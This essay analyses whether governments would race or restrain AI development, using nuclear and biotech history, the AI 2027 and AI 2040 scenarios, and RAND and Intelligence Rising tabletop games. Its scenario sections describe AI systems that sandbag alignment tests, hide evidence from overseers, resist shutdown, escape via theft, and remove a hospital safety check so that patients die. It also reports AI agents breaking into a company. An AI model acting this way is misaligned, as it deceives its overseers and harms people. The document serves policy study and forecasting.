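| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | High, though advisers disagreed | Yes, rightly | None from this weapon | Tests easy, research hard | Faster |
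| Long-range missiles, 1957–61 | Very high | Yes, but greatly exaggerated | None, but Sputnik was visible | Hard at first | Faster |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Modest, as tests could move underground | Yes, rightly | Fallout | Easy | Ban |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Low | Suspected | Little | Very hard | Renunciation |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Little considered | Hardly an issue | None | Fairly easy in open laboratories | Pause, then rules |

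The best predictor of whether leaders sped up or held back was how much military value they believed a technology had. They went faster when they thought a weapon might decide or prevent a war, and held back when they had another way to achieve the same end. Oppenheimer's committee thought the hydrogen bomb would add little, and a president who shared that view might have chosen differently.

Governments feared a rival every time they sped up, but they also feared one in 1963 and 1969, when they chose restraint, so this fear does not rule out restraint. In the terms of the game models, Nixon could accept the risk of a rival cheating because the United States would lose little by coming second in germ weapons. Truman's advisers disagreed more about how much the Soviet Union's actions would matter than about what those actions would be.

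Visible harm helped to produce the test ban, but the biologists paused their work although no accident had occurred. The test ban covered the tests that other countries could readily detect, so ease of checking seems to have determined its limits. Being able to detect tests was not enough in 1950, when Fermi and Rabi's pledge also relied on it. A test would have revealed a Soviet bomb only once the work was far advanced, which did little to reassure officials who thought coming second would be a disaster.

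Six cases cannot show how much each factor matters, especially when several change together. The choice of cases also biases the result, because crash programs are well documented, while a decision not to fund a weapon may leave little record. *Are you really in a race* selects races that rested on mistakes, although it acknowledges that states also underestimated rivals, as when an American estimate gave the Soviet Union a decade to build an atomic bomb.

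Ord treats the wartime atomic bomb as a kind of natural experiment, because Germany, Britain, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States all investigated it. All five set up programs, but only the United States made an enormous commitment. Japan had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists on the problem in 1943, after the German invasion had made it a lower priority. Looking only at the American case would therefore lead us to overestimate how often a warning produces a commitment that large. But the other four were held back mostly by cost, time and the war itself, and none of the five refused to start because the weapon was too dangerous. All five were also at war or preparing for it, so they are a poor sample of governments in general.

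### How far the comparison extends to AI

Ord lists several differences between the bomb and technologies such as AI: the world is not on the brink of total war, AI is not in itself a weapon, and companies may do much of the work. The first difference may be less reassuring than it sounds, because the United States was not in a total war in 1950 or 1957 either, and it sped up both times.

Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so development continues unless a government steps in. Work on the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, would have stayed slow without a presidential order, because Washington owned and funded the nuclear weapons laboratories. Restraint would also disrupt more business now. The hydrogen bomb had no civilian customers, and the biologists paused two years before the founding of Genentech, the company that did most to turn gene splicing into a business. A Manhattan Project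 for AI would start from an existing industry, whereas Roosevelt had to create one.

A second difference favors restraint. The builders of the atomic bomb mainly feared what an enemy would do with it, but an AI system that escaped control could harm the country that made it first. Fallout and escaped microbes also threatened the countries that produced them, and both led to limits, although those limits required fairly little sacrifice. The best test would be a decisive weapon that might destroy its own maker, and the atomic bomb briefly looked like one. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that it would not, and continued. According to *Are you really in a race*, Germany decided against a crash program partly because Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. Shortages of time and materials would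 probably have ruled out the program anyway.

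## How scenario forecasts model the government's choice

There is no good historical example of a government deciding whether to halt a decisive technology that might turn on its maker. Some forecasters have tried to work out how that decision would go by writing detailed fiction. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

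*AI 2027* has two endings, and only the race ending is a forecast. The team arrived at it by asking, for each period, what would most likely happen next. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point, though they state in an appendix heading that it "is not a recommendation."

### Before the branch point

Almost all of the US government's important choices before the two endings diverge favor speed or secrecy. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows officials a model that triples the pace of its research and hacks nearly as well as the best humans. A staffer sends the President a memo with options up to full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry warn against taking over a successful company, so the President only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. China then steals the model, and the President orders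 cyberattacks on DeepCent in response. In July, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then it has the President's support.

In the scenario AI 2027, the White House realizes in August that an intelligence explosion is under way. AI is making research 25 times as fast at OpenBrain, the leading American company, and 10 times as fast at DeepCent, its Chinese rival, which is two months behind. Officials conclude that they must keep going or suffer a catastrophic defeat. They tighten controls on chip exports and wiretap OpenBrain's employees. They also draw up plans to seize the data centers of other American companies and to bomb Chinese ones. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes control. China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

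In this forecast, believing a warning of an intelligence explosion makes the government speed AI up. It considers slowing down only two months later, after a separate warning that OpenBrain's AI may be working against the company.

### The vote on Agent-4

The AI, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about fiftyfold. The evidence against it is suggestive but weak. An older model notices that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to its network. Noise should hurt performance, so Agent-4 may have been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But Agent-4 does alignment research, which sometimes requires thinking about both, and each oddity could have an innocent explanation.

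OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to the previous model. The company's leaders hesitate, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and foreign leaders, including China's, demand a pause. The White House is also alarmed, partly by OpenBrain's power. It expands the company's contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee decides what to do with Agent-4, and Congress and the public can only pressure its members.

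The members have a lot to lose from a pause. In two months, Agent-4 makes as much algorithmic progress as would have taken about eight years at the old pace, so even a short pause would delay a lot of progress. Opponents argue that a pause would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The company executives and defense officials involved would also give up some of their own power. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, with research continuing at almost full speed.

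In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which learns what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. In November, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Its leader fears American power, and Chinese safety researchers have also presented a frightening case that AI could be misaligned. Most Americans favor talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop while it is winning. The race continues, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone.

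In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears. It first takes the fairly minor step of cutting off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Dozens of outside researchers then question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, which gives OpenBrain's leaders enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. A government unwilling to halt a project on weak evidence might still agree to a smaller step that could produce stronger evidence.

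The safer replacement speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The President responds by shutting down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. OpenBrain buys most of these companies' computing power, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement, but neither government wants to look weak or trusts the other to comply, so they do nothing.

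By January 2028, OpenBrain again has a model about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. In February the President chooses a strategy of outright victory over China, and superintelligence arrives in April. The slowdown has delayed OpenBrain by about three months. The slowdown gives OpenBrain time to build an AI that its researchers can understand, but it also leads to state takeover and then a faster race. China never slows down, because although it suspects that its own AI is misaligned, it sees no way to stop without falling further behind.

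The team's best guess was a race. Only two votes separate the scenario's endings because the team needed both to start from the same place, not because it thought they were equally likely.

In most of the game models, two governments that fear the technology may still race because each thinks the other will. But in the forecast's race ending, the United States refuses to stop because it is ahead, even though its rival is begging to stop. If that is realistic, better information about China's intentions would not be enough to restrain the United States. American leaders would also have to believe that winning the race could destroy them.

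### A race with several close competitors

In early 2026 a research fellow working with the AI Futures Project wrote a scenario in which OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. The fellow also assumed that Agent-4 resists shutdown and that the US government is somewhat more competent.

In this scenario, the government acts earlier, after an AI removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software and four patients receive fatal overdoses. The company's records show that the AI had identified the danger. Congress then requires companies to submit their most advanced models for national security tests and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI.

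When news of Agent-4's suspected misalignment leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model to test each other. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the government's experts judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, so the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. This response is stricter than the one in *AI 2027*, though the evidence is not much better. One likely reason is that the competitor's model, which looks safer, can keep running, so the country can shut down its most capable AI and stay in the race.

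The restraint doesn't last. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and by November the United States has fallen behind. The President transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to the competitor, which runs more than 300,000 automated researchers. A real halt comes only after Agent-4 has spread to other countries, Iran has attacked an American company's data center, and Russia and China have threatened a nuclear response. The leading AI systems then negotiate a settlement with one another, and governments sign a treaty that at first shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. This is far more restraint than in either ending of *AI 2027*.

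Other groups have considered several possible paths. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, prepared five scenarios with help from an independent group of experts. It also gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, such as *AI 2027*, so its scenarios are not fully independent of theirs. A 2025 research agenda sorts the possible geopolitical responses into an international halt, an American national project, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other. It favors a halt, and argues that the power to monitor and restrict AI development would also help against terrorism and other threats. A government that doubted the danger of misaligned AI might therefore still build the capacity to halt AI development.

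### A plan that assumes the government agrees

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, published a different kind of scenario, *AI 2040*. It presents what the team calls Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend." Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries act in their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them.

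*AI 2040* is an argument about what would happen if an American government chose restraint, including whether China would agree. It is not evidence that the government would make that choice.

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. A series of shocks convinces officials that they cannot control events while the race continues, but analysts insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone. In 2029 the President proposes a joint deal. China accepts because it has similar fears about social disruption and loss of control, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

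In the scenario detailed in Hamamoto's guide *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), both countries declare their computing power, let inspectors in and stop training new models. In 2030 they resume AI research, with nearly all of it public. They keep raising capabilities until AI matches the top human experts in every field, around 2035, then pause for several years to solve alignment. This would hardly feel like a slowdown to the public, since the economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. Alexander argues that such gains could satisfy people who would otherwise oppose a delay.

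The deal could collapse after years of building new data centers. Kokotajlo estimates that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast, so a renewed race could be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. The team proposes fitting new data centers with switches that let either country destroy them. Another option is to put American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. In a conflict, each country could easily seize the other's machines, so the owners would destroy them first.

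### What the authors expect to happen

The same team also estimated how likely governments are to take its advice. Hamamoto reports the odds that five team members gave for each of the main American responses. Hamamoto also reports estimates from one of the five, Eli Lifland, of how each response would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
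|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's program and spends the added lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
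| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

An indefinite shutdown, which the team calls Plan S, has no separate figures.

All five authors consider a race the most likely single path. Four of them put it at only 25–30%, but only part of the remaining probability is for government restraint. In Plan C a company slows itself down, and in Plan B the President takes control of a merged national project while attacking China's. In Plans A and C+, the government restrains American developers without sabotaging China. The highest odds any author gave for each of these two plans add up to only 40%, and the lowest add up to 11%. Including a shutdown would raise these totals somewhat.

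The numbers are guesses, and Lifland says he has little confidence in their precise values. They are still informative because these authors badly want a slowdown and have spent more time than almost anyone working out how to get one. The authors also disagree about how dangerous a race would be. Their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan D range from 10% to 55%.

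After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for a race from 30% to 20%, according to Lawfare. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo that month, report that the scenario authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo told them that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. When Axios asked about the political obstacles, he defended recommending good policy to an audience that is "probably not going to listen."

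### Objections and replies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the team's focus on competition with China reinforces a harmful story. If nobody can control superintelligence, there is no race to win, and describing one encourages governments to race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team used this framing because policymakers in Washington already think that way, but conceded that Ngo may be right. The objection also applies to *AI 2027*. Its widely read forecast that the United States will race and China will steal its models gives officials a reason to distrust China now.

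*AI 2040* also postpones almost all serious regulation until the United States and China have a deal. Kokotajlo now regrets this. Americans want rules for reasons unrelated to China, and a country that already restrains its own companies can offer a rival a working example. The usual objection to regulating earlier is that China would catch up. The team replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on leaked methods and on the outputs of American models, which they use to train their own. This is plausible while China is behind, but it would no longer be true if China caught up.

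In August the team therefore proposed several domestic measures to start with. The government could pause improvements in the most advanced models, or set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors enforce it. It could also require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers, or let them automate research only with models at least nine months old. At a Senate hearing in September, Kokotajlo recommended cutting the share of computing power that leading companies use for AI research from about half to around 10%. The last three measures would target the feedback loop while leaving the public free to use AI.

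A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, so they may never see a deal with China as the answer to public anger about AI. In the reader's view, candidates competing to sound tough on unpopular AI companies would find it simpler to promise to take them over. The reader also doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. Plan B in *AI 2040* does include a merged national project, but its purpose is to compete with China. In none of the main plans does the government take over the companies in order to stop them.

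Some critics want to go further than Plan A and shut down frontier development indefinitely. Plan A's authors think this might even be better, but they prefer Plan A mainly because they expect a shutdown agreement to collapse within about a decade, before anyone has solved alignment. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that a longer pause gives a cheat more time to build superintelligence in secret. Plan A itself would need to last about ten years, and Alexander points out that arms control agreements have a mixed record. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

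James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute questions the economics, doubting that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in a single year. The authors say they are unsure of the figures but confident that AI would transform the economy. If Pethokoukis is right, voters and companies would gain less from waiting through a slowdown, although slowing the technology might also be less urgent.

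### How the forecast has held up

*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate about technology. In August 2026 the team estimated that progress was running at about 70–90% of the speed it had predicted. Its predictions about governments have a more mixed record. It predicted that the Pentagon would start contracting directly with the leading company in late 2026, but by the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had already signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. It put China's best developer about six months behind in mid-2026, which matches Kokotajlo's estimate of the gap in August 2026. It also predicted that China would begin to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, with the leading researchers merging into one group over the following year. In July 2026, Alexander still listed Alibaba and DeepSeek as separate developers. The scenario was most clearly wrong about Washington's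 attitude to safety. In it, loss of control remains a side issue for the White House until the leak of October 2027, whereas Axios described the Trump administration in July 2026 as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. Officials took an interest more than a year earlier than predicted, but they have not yet faced the scenario's hardest test, which is whether they would give up a lead over China.

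## What officials and experts do in simulated AI crises

In a tabletop exercise, the organizers write only the crisis, and participants playing officials or company leaders decide how to respond. Because the participants can do things the organizers did not expect, an exercise is a somewhat better test of a forecast about governments than a fictional scenario, in which the writer also decides what the President does.

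RAND runs a series of crisis games called Day After AGI. According to Girven, who works on the series, it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. In the standard format, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear a briefing, discuss options prepared by their imaginary staffs, and recommend a course to the President. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world with politics much like today's.

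### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a simulated AI crisis. In the scenario, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

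Players debated what was holding American companies back and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some also wanted to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. All of these steps would speed up development.

Players disagreed about whether to accelerate. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored helping American developers or hindering Chinese ones. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The game models predict much the same split.

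Players also had to judge whether the technical claims were true. China's 12-month timetable might have been unrealistic, and the American company had an interest in describing its product as AGI. Players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable lead.

The scenario favors acceleration because it opens with a rival's crash program, continues with a request for help, and includes no sign that anyone's AI is out of control. Some players' willingness to seek an understanding with China is therefore more surprising than the calls for investment.

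### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025, simulates a loss of control over AI. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack takes over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives, which have spread around the world and begun to seize factories.

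*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players' recommendations in the first turn depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If China was responsible, players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

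The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government that spent the first week mobilizing against China would find it very hard to ask for China's help in the second. An early mistake about the source of an incident could therefore prevent cooperation when the need for it became clear. Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating possibly compromised data centers and strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

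Once the players knew AI agents were responsible, all four groups called for international cooperation, including with China, and wished a private channel to Beijing already existed. All four also wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

But the players concentrated on stopping the AI that was already loose. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that the groups wanted, and none is a slowdown in building more capable AI. Even when faced with a catastrophic loss of control, at least some players in every run argued that defending against such attacks would require AI, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly.

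### Does the kind of warning decide the response?

News of a Chinese program led many players to recommend acceleration, while news of a rogue AI led all four groups to seek China's help. This suggests that the kind of warning strongly affects how a government treats its rival. It is weaker evidence about whether the government would slow AI down, because two countries can cooperate against rogue agents while both keep building stronger models.

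The scenarios are also hard to compare because different people played them and the dangers differed in urgency as well as in kind. A Chinese project that might succeed in a year is easier to debate calmly than an attack that has already killed people.

Comparisons within each scenario are more informative. In Robot Insurgency, the same players responding to the same attack preferred opposite policies towards China depending on who they thought had caused it. In Two Moonshots, players who received the same warning disagreed because they ranked the dangers differently. A warning seems to matter most when it makes clear who or what the threat is. Otherwise, officials rely on what they already believed.

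RAND has also tested warnings about misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would not restrict AI development.

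*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the results of exercises with real senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet whose government had publicly backed and funded an AI developer. In the scenario, criminals were now using the developer's model for large-scale cyberattacks.

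Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of government and damaging a strategic asset. The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating whether they were in one. Their proposals included restricting access to the model, but in the second turn a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The government then lost most of its leverage.

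These exercises point to a drawback of acceleration that the game models leave out. A government that funds a national champion to keep up with rivals gives itself a reason not to restrain that company later. Public money could also give the government more influence, and one suggestion from the exercises was to use that influence to get better information from developers. But a government would probably have to negotiate for that information before the crisis.

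### Races and agreements in Intelligence Rising

RAND's players advise one government for two hours. In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2018, several teams compete over many simulated years, so each has to deal with the others' reactions. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

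In the basic version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies, typically from the United States and China. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policies and decides which AI research to pursue, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI," which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

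If all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. In most games, governments joined in by backing or funding companies. In a large minority, governments competed directly, which usually required some form of nationalization or public-private partnership. In American partnerships, the company often kept the final decision on deployment, while the government provided military protection.

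Government players mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were close to transformative AI. In some games, a government took strong safety measures early and then turned to other goals. US teams were often preoccupied with elections, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to disrupt earlier agreements. However, the facilitators say that even American players were not good at switching between presidents of different parties.

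Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party privately whether it wanted to comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Agreements drafted hurriedly near the end of a game generally failed to satisfy both states, and some collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict. Cooperation was most likely to succeed when players recognized the danger early, spent years of game time building trust and included strict verification in their agreements. The facilitators also came to think that rivals needed a guarantee that each could keep its own form of government after one of them built transformative AI.

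In the games, pausing development before reaching transformative AI often led to a better outcome. But no team that was ready to deploy such a system delayed because of immediate safety concerns, though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew the arguments for caution well. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

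This is some of the strongest evidence from the exercises that restraint becomes harder as the prize gets closer. It is not conclusive, because players are encouraged to gamble when a game is about to end. A real government would have to live with the result and would have more to gain from waiting. The team making the decision sometimes played a company, so the finding applies only partly to governments.

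The games often ended with several teams reaching transformative AI in the final turn, with a separate roll to decide whether each team's system was safe. If any system was unsafe, the story ended badly. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the leader to stop it from developing transformative AI, as theorists of preventive war would expect. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories, which slowed AI development without stopping it.

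Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented these results as support for the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe AI. But some of that competition comes from the rules. The designers deliberately made companies pull ahead unless governments acted early, and they gave the teams victory conditions. They also made nationalization harder for the American team than for the Chinese one. The frequency of races is therefore weak evidence about the real world. The players' refusal to delay deployment is stronger evidence, because they were free to choose otherwise.

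### When one government is determined to pause

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*. A count of how those games ended would be more useful than any single story, but a participant who described two of the AI Futures Project's games raises a point that is missing from the other exercises.

In one game, the US government was more competent and far more worried about AI than the participant expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was just as competent and worried, while everyone else behaved roughly as expected. China could not get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

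The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposed a deal, China would probably have lost the race without one, so it had good reason to accept almost any offer that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing Washington to support it. In the other game, China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear an AI takeover. China also had little time, because that game began only about nine months before superintelligence. It might have done better by pressing for a deal sooner.

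In both games the organizers decided in advance that one government would want to pause, so the games are not evidence of how likely that is. They do suggest that the effect of a warning depends heavily on which government it convinces, and that a warning that frightens only the country in second place may achieve very little.

### How far to trust the results

Most of the players were not people who would make these decisions. Of the 50 participants in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. One group had a single official and nine junior analysts. RAND asks players to represent the interests of their assigned office, but in the game players don't have to please a president, win an election or deal with company lobbyists.

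It is hard to know which way the results of these games are biased. People who volunteer for an exercise about AI may take its dangers more seriously than the average cabinet member, which would make restraint look too likely. Intelligence Rising recruited mainly by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk, and five of its games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on that risk. These players raced anyway, so too much concern about safety cannot explain the result. But a reckless decision in a game has no real consequences, which could make racing look too likely.

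The records are uneven too. RAND had notetakers at every session, but its analysts later chose which issues had been decisive, and the organizers made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs. Smith and colleagues report what groups discussed and wanted, but they didn't count votes for each policy. The evidence from Intelligence Rising depends more on memory, because facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The same three people helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results, and they exchanged impressions along the way. Their claims about what "usually" happened are informed impressions rather than measured frequencies.

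Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as preparedness, and the reports concentrate on what officials would need in a crisis. RAND does not intend the games as forecasts. A different kind of exercise could test whether officials would slow AI down or speed it up. Organizers would randomly assign participants to groups. Some groups would learn only that an American company had started an intelligence explosion, while others would also learn that a Chinese company was a month behind. All the groups would choose from the same list of options, from a subsidy to a full halt, and the organizers would count the votes. RAND has suggested that it may take a step in this direction by repeating its Robot Insurgency scenario with players who can quickly identify the attacker.

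## How a national security establishment could take over AI development

In most games of Intelligence Rising, governments backed or funded AI companies, and in many they took partial control. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a similar outcome in reality in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, using "AGI" to mean a system that could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into less than a year.

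Aschenbrenner reasoned that once officials saw AI as a technology that could decide wars, they would not leave it to a startup, just as Roosevelt would not have left the atomic bomb to one. He argued that a startup could not protect its models from Chinese spies, and that its chief executive would hold a power that belongs under a military chain of command. He thought the companies might join a national effort more or less voluntarily, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, and did not expect outright nationalization.

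A government could take over AI development to speed it up. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended this in November 2024. Its report, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

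### How likely is a government project?

*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate the probability of Aschenbrenner's prediction. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. The experts' backgrounds included the Defense Department, the CIA and AI companies. Participants made private estimates, saw one another's reasoning and some historical data, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again.

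The question concerned the first AI system to make research on algorithms ten times as fast. Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build it by the end of 2035. The project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when development started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

The historical data covered 35 American innovations. The government led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the notable AI models. Weighting the five groups equally gives a 59% chance of a government-led project. But past megaprojects may be a poor guide, because they often needed public money, whereas private investors already fund most frontier AI.

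The participants estimated 34% on average, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. Eight of the 11 raised their estimates because of the historical data, but the discussion barely narrowed their disagreements. They also estimated how likely a project was to take each possible form.

| Form of government project | Average estimate | A reason to expect it | An obstacle |
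|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Contract with a single company | 9% | The company would gain money and some legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Officials could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
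| Nationalization midway through development | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for decisive action | The public and lobbyists would probably object |
| Legal compulsion of a single company | 3% | A rival's breakthrough could call for a quick response | Companies already want to build such a system |

Participants thought fear of China was the strongest reason to expect a government project. On the other hand, four thought Washington would rather support private companies than lead a project, and four thought the technology might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. One added that officials might not find a speedup in research very striking. If so, the government could miss the warning that matters most for an intelligence explosion and react to a later, more obvious one.

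The 34% excludes later takeovers, such as the government taking charge of the model a month after a company had finished it. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system once it existed. The estimate also doesn't indicate whether a government project would go faster or slower, since the power to start and stop development could be used to do either.

### From contracts to seizure

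A contract is the least forceful way for the government to gain control. As a customer, it can set conditions on security, access and permitted uses, but the company still decides what to train and when. The government could gain more influence by paying for development or by persuading several companies to pool their work. One workshop participant pointed out that such a consortium might need only coordination, not money from Congress.

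An equity stake would make the government a part-owner. The Trump administration has used equity stakes more than its recent predecessors. It made the government the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). Shares can bring votes and board seats, and "golden shares" can carry a veto over particular decisions. The government could use these powers to restrain a company, but would lose money if restraint reduced the company's value.

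The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defense. It also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use this second power to reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would effectively ban private frontier development without formally nationalizing any company. A literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but it is doubtful that a president could do it without Congress or the courts.

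The same power could therefore speed up one project and stop all the others, as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

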